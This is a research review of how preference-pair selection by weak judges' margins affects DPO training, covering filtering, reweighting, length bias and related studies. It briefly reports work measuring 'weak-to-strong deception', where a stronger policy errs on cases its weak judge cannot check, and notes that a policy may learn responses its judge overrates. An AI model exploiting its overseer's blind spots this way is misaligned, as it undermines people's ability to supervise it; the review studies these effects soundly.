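A policy trained on the most confident 30% of labels must outperform one trained on a random 30% to show that confidence matters. Afzali and colleagues did not run that comparison. It is needed because policies can improve when they train on less data, as Lin and colleagues' Mistral-7B policy did with the best random subset.

Filtering also reduced the number of training steps, because every policy trained for five passes over its data. A policy trained on 30% of the pairs would have received 30% as many updates. DPO can overfit when it repeats the same pairs, particularly if many labels are wrong, so stopping earlier might have helped the policy trained on all the labels as much as filtering did. If the starting models for the filtered runs also learned from only the filtered responses, they may have been weaker, which would raise gold reward accuracy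 for the reason given above.

Reweighting is less open to this objection because it keeps all the pairs and all the updates. A good control would be to shuffle the weights among the pairs, which preserves their distribution but removes their connection to the judge's confidence. For filtering, a good control would be to train on a random 30% and on the least confident 30%, each for the same number of steps. The closest thing to this with a weak judge is Tao and Li's comparison of equal-sized subsets (4.78 against 4.57), but it selected pairs by agreement with people, which requires human labels for every pair, rather than by the judge's margin.

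### How weak were the judges?

The largest OPT policy has a hundred times as many parameters as OPT-125M, but it may not be much more capable on this task. Afzali and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 judges of four sizes and measured their agreement with human labels. Average agreement across harmlessness, helpfulness and TL;DR rose only from 62.5% for the judge with half a billion parameters to 65.7% for the one with seven billion. Training on more human labels did not help much either. OPT-125M reached 64.8% agreement with 30% of the labels and 64.9% with half.

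The likely explanation is that the human labels are inconsistent, which limits how well any judge can predict them. In that case, the small judge and the large policy are about equally good at predicting which chatbot reply a crowd worker would pick, and the experiments show that a small judge can replace a large one on a task where the large one has little advantage. They provide less evidence about the case of the two proofs, where the policy could recognise the false step and the judge could not.

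One result bears on what happens as the policy outgrows its judge. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the judge, the advantage of reweighting over human labels on HH-RLHF shrank as the policy grew:

| Qwen2.5 policy | Human labels | Reweighted labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 53.4% | 63.3% | +9.9 |
| 3B | 66.0% | 73.3% | +7.3 |
| 7B | 71.1% | 75.2% | +4.1 |
| 14B | 78.8% | 80.6% | +1.8 |

The differences on TL;DR fell in the same way, from 8.5 points to 1.8. Afzali and colleagues suggest that larger models start from a better baseline and have less room to improve. That doesn't fit the Qwen scores very well, because the larger policies improved on their starting models more often. The OPT policies showed no steady trend, so the differences may not generally shrink as policies get larger. If they do, a judge this small would soon lose its advantage over human labels.

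### Responses the judge has not seen before

All the results above use existing response pairs from HH-RLHF, and the judge had trained on other responses from that dataset. In online DPO, the policy instead writes two new responses to each prompt during training, a judge labels them, and the policy learns from the labeled pair before writing more.

Afzali and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-3B policy only on confident labels from a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-0.5B. For comparison, they also used a dedicated reward model of the same size as the judge, trained by others.

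| How the Qwen2.5-3B policy was trained | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New responses, dedicated reward model | 85.3% | 66.9% |
| New responses, weak judge with reweighting | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| New responses, weak judge without reweighting | 56.3% | 44.1% |
| Existing responses, weak judge with reweighting | 61.3% | 56.6% |

With the weak judge, the policy hardly improved on HH-RLHF and got worse on TL;DR. The dedicated reward model was no larger, so the judge's size can't be the reason. (The last row is again lower than the main experiment, which reports 73.3% and 62.7% for what seems to be the same training.)

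Afzali and colleagues' explanation is that the judge learned from one kind of response and then had to label another. As evidence, they converted responses to numerical vectors with BERT, an older language model, and plotted them in two dimensions. The policy's new responses formed a separate cluster from those in the dataset. This shows that the responses differ, but not that the judge labels the new ones less accurately. Comparing its labels on the new pairs with those of people or a trusted reward model would test that. The policy may also have found responses that the judge overrates, since training on new responses gives it many chances to do so and a fixed dataset gives it none.

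Whichever explanation is right, reweighting by the judge's confidence made almost no difference. It helped by two points on TL;DR and hurt by one on HH-RLHF. Filtering by margin probably would not have prevented the failure either, because a margin is only the gap between two scores, and an unfamiliar response can get a very high or very low score for no good reason. The failure matters in practice because having the policy write its own responses is the cheapest way to get unlabelled pairs, and a cheap judge would be most useful for labelling them.

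Le and colleagues found a related weakness in reward models trained on a weak judge's labels. They added a loss that encourages the larger model to make confident predictions of its own, so that it copies fewer of the judge's mistakes. When Qwen3-1.7B labelled pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF for Qwen3-8B, the larger model did well on that dataset, but on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs it scored −0.39 points on their measure of net transfer, where zero means no improvement over the judge. The method makes the larger model more confident but doesn't remove any pairs, so the result is only indirect evidence about filtering.

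### Other studies with weak judges

Afzali and colleagues presented their work at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. No one appears to have independently replicated it yet. The closest study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), comes from the same laboratory at EPFL in Switzerland and has two of the same authors.

It also used Qwen2.5-0.5B to label harmlessness pairs for a Qwen2.5-7B policy, but human labels worked clearly better. With GPT-4o evaluating the responses, the policy had a win rate of 61.5% when it learned from one judge's labels and 67.0% when it learned from human labels. The weak model itself scored 59.8%, so the judge's labels recovered 23% of the gain that human labels produced over the weak model. In the filtering experiment by Afzali and colleagues, which used the same two models on harmlessness pairs,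 the policy scored 66.9% with the judge's labels and 65.1% with human labels. The two studies trained and evaluated their policies differently, but their conflicting results are still a reason not to treat it as settled that weak labels work as well as human ones.

Jeon and colleagues mainly studied judges that label unfamiliar data. They trained three Qwen2.5-0.5B judges on helpfulness pairs, had them label harmlessness pairs, and let the 7-billion-parameter policy learn during training how much to rely on each judge. This raised its win rate from 61.4% with a single judge to 64.0%. The method weights whole judges rather than individual pairs, but the student first trains only on examples on which all the judges agree, which is a kind of confidence filter. When they tested that step separately on image classification, training only on the agreed examples gave 50.1% accuracy, compared with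 49.8% for training on everything, so the filter by itself contributed very little.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested a stricter filter in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They trained small judges such as GPT-2-Large to recognise harmless responses and had them label pairs for stronger policies, up to Mistral-7B. The policies also trained on pairs that rewarded helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness, and this caused new mistakes. The researchers measured the share of these mistakes that fell on pairs the strong model could judge confidently and correctly after training on true labels, but the weak judge could not. They call this share a deception score, though it measures only where the mistakes fall and is not evidence of intent.

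They then kept only the labels that were both confident and correct, which no real filter could do without knowing the right answers. The share did not fall. Since it is a proportion, the filter might still have reduced the total number of mistakes, but even entirely correct labels did not make the policy more reliable on the pairs that its judge could not assess. The share did fall somewhat when a model of intermediate size learned from the weak judge and then labelled pairs for Mistral-7B, perhaps because the intermediate model could judge some of the pairs that the small one could not.

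## How large should the margin be when building pairs for policy training?

Experimenters can widen the margin by sampling many responses to each prompt and choosing which two to pair, which keeps the number of pairs the same. They can also keep only the finished pairs with the largest margins, but this shrinks the dataset.

Most of the judges in these experiments are at least as strong as the policies. They range from reward models of about the policy's size to GPT-4o and a 235-billion-parameter model. Small margins more often reflect real near-ties when the judge is capable, so the results mainly show how useful close pairs are when the labels are fairly good. A threshold that suits these judges may not suit one with 125 million parameters.

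Most of the studies evaluate the policy with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the policy's responses to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons the policy wins after a statistical correction for response length.

### Choosing two responses out of hundreds

A common recipe samples five responses per prompt, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the best with the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that sampling more responses often made the results worse. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, the length-controlled win rate rose from 45.2% with five samples to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

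To find out why, they sampled 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with ArmoRM, a reward model about the same size as the policy. For each prompt, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores and picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven responses give 21 possible pairs, so they built 21 datasets, each with one pair per prompt, and used DPO to train each of four policies on every dataset.

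For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the response at μ + 2σ with the one at μ − 2σ gave a win rate of 48.18%. Pairing the best of all 200 responses with the worst gave 43.11%. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ, two good responses that are close together, gave 34.63%, still well above the untrained policy's 23.75%. None of the 21 datasets made any policy worse than its starting point.

They repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples per prompt, which shows more clearly how the win rate depends on the rejected response:

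| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

Policy training suffers when the rejected response is close in quality to the chosen one. Using a below-average rejected response helps only slightly more than using an average one, and using the very worst response lowers performance by seven points or more.

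Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop in performance at the extreme to overfitting, since the best-against-worst pairs had the lowest training loss. They also argue that these pairs leave little to learn from, because the gap between the highest and lowest of $n$ normally distributed scores grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ and the logarithm of the sigmoid flattens out at large gaps. But this argument relies on the gap in the reward model's scores, whereas DPO uses the policy's implicit margin, which is 0 for every pair at the start of training. A simpler explanation is that the worst of 400 responses is often broken in some obvious way, so the policy can lower the loss by avoiding such faults, which it rarely commits anyway.

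Their own recipe uses the worst of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of all $n$ as the chosen one. With 400 samples it reached 49.1%, while pairing the best with the worst reached 42.0%. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. Under a normal distribution it averages only about 1.2σ below the mean, but according to the table this hardly matters.

Under the random-error model from earlier, which is only a rough guide, a weaker judge needs a wider score gap to reach the same label quality. The noisy judge, whose errors have twice the spread of the true differences, mislabels 36% of the pairs it scores one standard deviation apart and 8% of those it scores four apart. The accurate judge mislabels 24% and 0.2%. A wider gap helps only if the judge's errors are random, because a judge that favours length, given 200 responses to pick from, will tend to pair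 a very long one with a very short one.

Large margins also worked better for models that generate images. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated four images per prompt, scored them with the reward model ImageReward, and compared three ways of choosing from the six possible pairs. Training on the pair with the largest margin improved the model fastest and gave the best final result. Training on the pair with the smallest margin improved it slowly, and training on all six pairs fell in between.

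Chen and colleagues then stopped using pairs and weighted each image by its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In their example, four images score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. The weights are about 1.7, −0.5, −0.6 and −0.6, so training promotes the first image and barely distinguishes the other three. This worked better than training on the largest-margin pairs. But dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences. Four images scored 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.47 get weights from about 1.3 to −1.3. Chen and colleagues skip a group only when all its scores are identical, so a group of near-ties counts as much as one with a clear winner.

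### Training on a tenth of UltraFeedback

The experiments by Deng and colleagues, who argue that wrong labels shrink a model's parameters, filter finished pairs much more severely. They keep 6,000 pairs, a tenth of the dataset. Each pair has two margins. One comes from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The other is an implicit margin from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, computed after training it with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. They convert each margin to a probability that the label is right, by a straight line between a lower and an upper limit, and combine the two:

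$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Two probabilities of 80% combine to give 94%, while 80% and 20% give 50%. The formula assumes that the two sources make independent errors. It is meant to demote any pair on which either margin is low, but it fails to do so when the other margin reaches its upper limit, because that probability is then 1 and so is the result.

They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policies on two datasets. The first is the original UltraFeedback, which has ratings from GPT-4. The second is Llama-UltraFeedback, for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated five responses to each prompt and PairRM picked the best and worst. PairRM is the small reward model that Yang and colleagues also used. The table shows length-controlled win rates.

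| Training pairs | UltraFeedback, base policy | UltraFeedback, instruct policy | Llama-UltraFeedback, base policy | Llama-UltraFeedback, instruct policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 22.9% | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Random 10% | 12.3% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| 10% with the most similar responses | 13.9% | 28.2% | 11.1% | 35.0% |
| 10% with the largest reward-model margins | 16.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 35.1% |
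| 10% with the largest implicit margins | 19.3% | 29.7% | 18.9% | 33.7% |
| 10% with the highest combined probability | 19.5% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| All pairs | 17.3% | 28.6% | 19.9% | 32.3% |

The third row selects pairs by how the responses relate to the prompt rather than by a judge's margin. The combined filter scores 4.9 to 10.1 points higher than a random tenth of the pairs. Both subsets are the same size and are used for two training passes, so the gain can't come from more data or more updates. The gain over training on all the pairs is smaller, at 1.4 to 4.1 points.

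Selecting pairs by the reward model's margin alone gave worse results than the full dataset in both UltraFeedback columns and better results in both Llama-UltraFeedback columns. This may be because GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback contain fewer errors for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to catch than PairRM's labels in Llama-UltraFeedback. That is only a guess, since the responses also differ between the datasets. If it's right, the Llama-UltraFeedback columns show the effect of a stronger model checking a weak judge's labels, which is a different method from relying on the weak judge's own margins.

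An earlier experiment separated close pairs from reversed ones. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets and had GPT-4 compare its responses with a reference:

| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest positive reward-model margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward-model margins near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
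| Most negative reward-model margins | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on pairs with margins near zero gave worse results than training on random pairs on every dataset, even though the random sample included some strongly reversed pairs. Right and wrong labels near zero partly cancel, as they did for the reward models trained on separate bands. On HH-RLHF, training on the pairs with the largest margins was slightly worse than random selection and far worse than using all the pairs. Deng and colleagues suggest this was because the reward model had not learned to assess that kind of dialogue.

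The combined filter also worked for other policies trained on 6,000 pairs. Compared with using all pairs, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 18.0% to 26.0% for Mistral-7B and from 39.7% to 46.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate rose only from 50.0% to 50.2%, though the uncorrected win rate rose by 2.9 points. Qwen2.5-14B is the only policy here that is larger than both of the models that supplied the margins. A single run is too little to show that the filter helps less when the policy is larger than those models, but the comparison is worth repeating.

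In a further test, the policy wrote new responses to 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds, and the filter kept a quarter of the pairs. After the third round, the instruct policy reached 48.5% with the filter and 44.5% without it. The base policy did slightly worse with the filter after one round (16.4% against 17.6%) but better after the third (32.3% against 29.0%).

### When the judge and the policy disagree about a pair

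Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* that two filters can rank the same pairs in opposite orders. One common rule keeps pairs with a large judge margin. Another, which Yang and colleagues recommend, keeps pairs with a small implicit margin. If a pair is clear to both the judge and the policy, the first rule keeps it and the second discards it. The reverse happens when neither can separate the pair.

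Their solution comes from the theory behind DPO. At the optimum, the policy's implicit margin equals the judge's margin, so the judge's margin is a target and the implicit margin shows how far the policy has come. Their measure, alignment potential, is the remaining distance:

$$M_{AP} = |r(y_c) - r(y_r)| - |h(y_c) - h(y_r)|$$

Here $r$ is the judge's score and $h$ is the policy's implicit reward. In DPO, $h$ is 0 for every response before training. The method therefore uses the implicit reward from SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, in which $h$ is β times the response's average log-probability per token. The ranking depends almost only on the judge when β is small and almost only on the policy when β is large, so the user has to tune β.

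The four pairs from earlier show the effect, with invented margins for the policy:

| Pair | Judge's margin | Policy's margin | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Ibuprofen | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Birthday greetings | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Two proofs | 0.1 | 1.5 | −1.4 |

The ibuprofen pair ranks first because the judge distinguishes between its two answers and the policy does not. The Canberra pair has the largest judge margin, but training on it would teach the policy little more.

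The absolute values protect against some of the judge's mistakes. In one real example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while the policy scored the right one 5.5 higher. Without absolute values, the distance would be 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and the mislabelled pair would rank near the top. With them, the distance is 0.7, below the average of 1.3. When the researchers had GPT-4 relabel the top 10% of pairs under each version, its labels matched the reward model's more often on the pairs chosen with absolute values.

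This protection depends on the policy having a large margin of its own. If a weak judge prefers a long, faulty proof by 2.0 and the policy's margin is only 0.1, the alignment potential is 1.9, and the wrong label enters the training set.

Using ArmoRM as the judge, Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential, about 24,000 pairs. Length-controlled win rates were 2.5 and 6.2 points higher than after training on a random 40%. On Arena-Hard, a second benchmark of open-ended prompts, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting by a large judge margin or a small implicit margin alone also helped, but less. They also prove that always training on the pair with the largest remaining distance takes less than half as many steps as selecting pairs at random. The proof assumes the true rewards are known, so it does not cover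 wrong labels or the absolute values.

Deng and colleagues, by contrast, found that pairs with near-zero implicit margins were worse than random pairs on all three datasets. Their margins come from a model that had already learned from some of the labels, so a near-zero margin casts doubt on the label itself. Huang and colleagues instead measure the policy before any preference training.

Some filters don't use a judge's margin. *RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) filters human-labeled pairs from HH-RLHF. It computes each pair's margin under the untrained policy and under a copy trained on the full dataset. It then removes pairs whose margin was negative and fell further, along with some of those whose margin stayed small. Removing 6% of the pairs raised the length-controlled win rate against the starting model by 2.1 to 3.7 points for four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. For the smallest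 Llama model, results were best with about 10% removed and declined beyond that. The study had no control that removed the same share of pairs at random.

The printed formula for thinning keeps pairs with small margins and drops pairs with large ones, which contradicts the written description. This looks like a sign error. The margins have a standard deviation of about 140, so with the stated threshold of 14 the printed formula would remove most of the dataset instead of 6%.

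A policy's own margin is less useful when many labels are wrong. In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a margin filter as a baseline while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback. Their own method drops a pair when its gradient points against the average gradient of the other pairs in the same small batch. On clean data, the margin filter reached 56.5% accuracy on held-out preferences and the gradient method reached 56.8%. When the researchers corrupted 40% of the training pairs by mismatching responses and flipping labels, accuracy fell to 48.6% and 52.0%, respectively. On the corrupted data, the margin filter still did better than no filtering, while removing 10% of the pairs at random brought smaller or less steady gains. The margin filter could hardly have solved the problem, because it too removed only 10% of the pairs and took its margins from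 a model that was learning from the corrupted ones. Raising the share to 20% or 40% did not close the gap between the margin filter and the gradient method. These accuracy figures measure how well the policy ranks given responses, not the quality of what it writes.

### Raising the minimum gap from one to five

Direct Nash Optimization, which Rosset and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs repeated rounds of DPO with a minimum margin. In each round, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, a stronger model rates them together with a response of its own, and the policy trains on pairs whose ratings differ by at least the margin. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, the 2026 study whose pair counts appeared earlier, tested five minimum margins. The policy was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and GPT-4o rated the responses from 0 to 6. The win rates below are against GPT-4o's responses,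 and GPT-4o was also the grader.

| Minimum gap | Pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 36.6% | 41.2% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 37.7% | 42.9% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 37.4% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 38.1% | 41.9% |

The length-controlled win rate changed by at most 2.4 points while the number of pairs fell by a factor of 82. Every setting improved on the untrained policy's 31.7%. With 32 pairs per update and one pass over the data, the strictest setting gives about 57 updates and the loosest more than 4,000, not counting pairs carried over from earlier rounds. Such a small number of updates was surprisingly effective, which suggests that most of the other pairs were redundant for this benchmark.

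The differences between thresholds are too small to rank them. The study ran each setting once, and the sampling error of a single uncorrected win rate is up to 1.9 points. Another run with the same minimum gap of two but different training scripts scored 43.9% instead of 37.7%, so implementation details mattered more than the threshold. The models date from 2024, and GPT-4o rated the training data, wrote some of the responses, graded the results and was the opponent.

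The sweep also did not include a run on all the pairs. Its loosest setting comes fairly close, because the ratings are whole numbers and a minimum gap of one removes only ties. But every setting also required the chosen response to score at least five, which excluded pairs of mediocre responses.

In 2024, Rosset and colleagues had already found that filtering for large margins was better than training on all pairs, for a policy with 7 billion parameters and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Their reason for filtering was partly mathematical. In their theory, a response's reward is its expected win rate against the current policy, a number between 0 and 1, and the training target for a pair is the sigmoid of the difference between the two rewards. Without rescaling, that target can't exceed $\sigma(1)$, about 73%, but DPO treats the label as certain. Keeping only pairs with large differences reduces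 the resulting error. The 2026 sweep doesn't contradict their result, since it only compares one filter with another.

### How two pipelines set their thresholds

Recent pipelines tend to combine a minimum margin with rules about the responses. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, a judge checks each response about an image against a list of criteria written for that question. Each criterion has a weight of 1 to 3, and the judge gives the response a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on it. The judge scores every response three times, and the reward is the weighted sum of the median scores for each criterion.

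The chosen response must get full credit on every essential criterion, except that one may get partial credit. The rejected response must fail an essential criterion or get partial credit on at least two. Pairs that meet both conditions must also have a reward gap of at least δ. The pipeline then takes the four remaining pairs with the largest gaps for each question, using no response more than twice. Because the reward is a sum rather than an average, questions with more criteria can produce larger gaps, so the same δ is stricter for questions with few criteria.

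The judge and the policy were versions of the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the judge had the criteria and reference answers written by more capable models. Training raised the policy's average on three benchmarks from 81.1 to 82.7. Selecting pairs only by whether the final answer was right lowered it to 75.8. That comparison supports using detailed criteria over a right-or-wrong check, but it doesn't isolate the effect of δ.

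In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 to 7 billion parameters to transcribe scanned documents. They had five candidate transcriptions for each of 23,726 pages, which made 237,260 pairs. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored every transcription from 0 to 1,000 on completeness, accuracy, formatting and adherence to the required file format. Several stages of filtering left 49,170 pairs, about 21%. The researchers checked how sensitive the outcome was to the thresholds and had people review random samples.

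Cardoso and colleagues overrode their usual selection to keep endlessly repeating transcriptions as rejected responses wherever possible, because they wanted to remove this fault. This worked in one 3-billion-parameter model, where the share of pages with runaway repetition fell from 1.6% to 0.2%. Transcription quality barely changed in most of the models, but in one it dropped from 0.819 to 0.793. They report no run on the unfiltered pairs.

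### What else changes with the margin

The table brings the experiments together. Effects are in points of length-controlled win rate unless it says otherwise.

| Study | Judge or source of margins | Policy | Selection | Share kept | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | ArmoRM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | μ + 2σ against μ − 2σ | One pair per prompt | Best against worst of 200 | +5.1 |
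| Deng and colleagues | 8B reward model and 3B implicit margin | Llama 3, 8B | Highest combined probability | 10% | Random 10%; all pairs | +4.9 to +10.1; +1.4 to +4.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | ArmoRM and the policy | Llama 3, 8B; Gemma 2, 9B | Highest alignment potential | 40% | Random 40% | +2.5; +6.2 |
| *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1, 8B | Minimum gap of 1 to 5 | From 148,764 pairs to 1,815 | None | Range of 2.4 |
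| Ru and colleagues | The policy and a trained copy | Llama 3.2 and Pythia, 1–3B | Drop falling and small margins | 94% | All pairs | +2.1 to +3.7 |
| Jia and colleagues | The policy | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Policy's own margin | 90% | Random 90%; all pairs | Better with corrupted labels |
| Chen and colleagues | ImageReward | Image generator | Largest of six margins | One pair in six | All pairs | Better images |
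| *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* | 30B model with criteria | Same 30B model | Gap of δ plus quality rules | At most four pairs per question | Untrained policy | +1.6 benchmark points |
| Cardoso and colleagues | 235B model | 3–7B | Several filters | 21% | Before DPO | Less repetition, similar quality |

Only three of these studies (Deng et al., Huang et al. and Jia et al.) compare their selected data with a random subset of the same size. Without that comparison, a gain may come from less training, and a loss may come from having too little data. In the sweep from one to five, the amount of data changes along with the margin, so the flat result could hide two effects that cancel out.

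Widening the gap also changes which responses are in the pairs. In that sweep the chosen responses stayed equally good while the rejected ones got much worse, so the policy was learning from a different kind of mistake at each threshold. The gap alone doesn't determine the result. In the 400-sample experiment, pairing a response at μ + 2σ with an average one gave 46.8%, while pairing the highest-scoring response with one at μ + σ gave only 42.3%. The gap is about 2σ in both cases if scores are normally distributed, since the highest-scoring response would then lie about 3σ above the mean.

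Filtering across a whole dataset also changes the mix of prompts. If a policy answers a simple prompt well every time, all the margins for that prompt are small and the filter removes it. Deng and colleagues report that low-margin pairs often come with low-quality prompts, so part of the benefit may come from dropping those prompts. Comparing against a random subset does not control for this, because a random subset keeps the original mix.

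Xiao and colleagues' design avoids several of these problems because every dataset has the same prompts and the same number of pairs, and researchers can hold the chosen response fixed while varying the rejected one. Repeating the experiment with a judge much smaller than the policy would show how much the best margin changes when the scores are noisier.

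## Does removing ambiguous pairs bias what the stronger model learns?

Removing ambiguous pairs can bias the policy even as it makes the remaining labels more accurate. If the judge has a systematic error, such as favouring longer responses, that error can account for a larger share of the remaining labels. Some topics or values may lose more pairs than others. The policy may form strong preferences between equally good responses because it never trains on ties. It also gets no guidance on the pairs where the judge was unsure, so it has to generalize from the pairs that remain.

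The evidence for these effects is uneven. Few researchers have looked for bias by comparing filtered with unfiltered data, so many of the relevant findings come from experiments on related questions.

### A judge that favours longer responses

Take the random-error model from earlier and add one systematic error. Every pair has a longer and a shorter response, and the true gap, $T$, is now the longer response's quality minus the shorter one's. The longer response is better half the time. As with the accurate judge earlier, $T$ and the random error $E$ both have a standard deviation of 1, but this judge also gives the longer response a bonus of one point:

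$$M = T + E + 1$$

The judge chooses the longer response if $M$ is positive. A filter then keeps pairs where $M$ is above 1 or below −1.

| | All pairs | Margin above 1 in size |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs kept | 100% | 58% |
| Wrong labels | 32% | 22% |
| Labels that favour the longer response | 76% | 86% |
| Pairs in which the longer response really is better | 50% | 65% |
| Share of the wrong labels that favour the longer response | 91% | 98% |
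| Correct labels among pairs where the shorter response is better | 42% | 38% |

The filter removes many wrong labels, but it makes the length bias worse. It keeps a label favoring the longer response whenever $T + E$ is above 0, which happens half the time, because the length bonus supplies the first point. It keeps a label favoring the shorter response only if $T + E$ is below −2, which happens 8% of the time. On pairs where the shorter response is better, the labels it keeps are even less accurate than the full set.

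Part of the bias comes from which pairs the filter keeps rather than from their labels. A perfect judge relabelling the kept pairs would still prefer the longer response in 65% of them.

What the policy learns from this depends on what it can recognise. The next table sorts the pairs by their true gap and shows how often the label favours the longer response.

| True gap | All pairs | Margin above 1 in size |
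|---|---|---|
| Longer response better by 1 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Equally good | 84% | 96% |
| Shorter response better by 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Shorter response better by 2 | 16% | 4% |

With or without the filter, the shorter response has to be a full point better to win half the time, so the judge's trade-off between quality and length stays the same. The filter makes the labels more one-sided when the shorter response's quality advantage is larger or smaller than one point. A policy that recognises both quality and length would therefore learn the same trade-off more strongly, much as it would with a lower $\beta$ in DPO.

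A policy that learns mainly from length, which is far easier to detect than quality, would be worse off. Longer responses would win 86% of the time in its training data instead of 76%. In the Bradley–Terry model, this raises the learned reward for being the longer response from 1.15 to 1.85. Real policies probably fall between these two cases.

Reweighting has almost the same effect as filtering here. With Afzali and colleagues' weighting, the pairs won by the longer response carry 84% of the total weight.

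### Length bias in real judges

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 for a bias toward longer answers. They sampled 100 answers from the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna for each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers in both orders. If its two verdicts differed, they counted the pair as a draw.

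GPT-4 still tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. Filtering by order consistency would keep exactly these verdicts and drop the draws. But Vicuna's longer blog posts may also have been better, which would partly justify the preference.

Saito and colleagues compared GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's choices with the human choices in HH-RLHF. People favoured longer replies in that dataset too. Both models mostly agreed with people when they had chosen the longer reply, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. The researchers measured this difference with a score that is 0 if length makes no difference to agreement. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

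If we read these scores as the gap between the two agreement rates, we can roughly compare them with the example. The example's judge, with its one-point bonus, would score 0.52, making it more biased than either model. A bonus of about 0.6 reproduces GPT-4's score, and a bonus of 0.8 reproduces GPT-3.5's. With a bonus of 0.6, the same filter raises the longer response's share of wins from 66% to 75%, which is a smaller effect than in the example but still a large one.

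These are old models, and length bias varies with the judge and the task. In an earlier test, Zheng and colleagues padded answers containing lists by repeating items. This fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 more than 90% of the time and GPT-4 less than 10% of the time. Saito and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 preferred shorter summaries on some criteria. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, cite research suggesting that length and an assertive tone sway small language models more than large ones. That is a reason to expect a weak judge to be at least as biased as GPT-4 was, though none of these studies measured how length relates to a weak judge's margins.

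Afzali and colleagues present four selected pairs on which their weak judge made confident mistakes, or at least confidently disagreed with people. Each pair has a weight above 0.9. In one, a user wants to get away with not paying taxes, and neither reply deals with the question. The judge preferred the one saying "You can download it from your browser", with a weight of 0.9999. This corresponds to a score margin of about 10, so a margin filter would almost certainly keep the pair. In another, a user asks how to make a neighbour's dog fly by tying balloons to it, and the judge preferred a reply that recommends getting proper training first.

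In at least one of the four pairs, the judge was not obviously wrong. When a user asked which foods curb the appetite, the judge chose a reply that names some foods, while the human chose one about drinking water and exercising. Afzali and colleagues present these pairs as a reason to give confident labels more weight. The pairs were hand-picked, so they show that a confident label can be bad, but not how often that happens.

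One sample output from Afzali and colleagues looks like length bias in a trained policy. A Reddit user describes a breakdown of trust in about 60 words. The starting model summarises the post in 40 words, while the reweighted policy takes 62, more than the post itself. Afzali and colleagues list this as an example of improvement. Among their sample answers to ordinary questions, some are longer than the starting model's and some are shorter. Comparing average response lengths under filtered, reweighted and unfiltered training would be easy and much more informative.

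### Which preferences drop out

Removing ambiguous pairs can change how well a dataset covers different qualities. If friendliness is easier for the judge to recognise than clarity, its labels will be uncertain for more of the pairs that differ mainly in clarity. The filter will then remove more of those pairs, and a stronger model trained on the rest will learn less about clarity.

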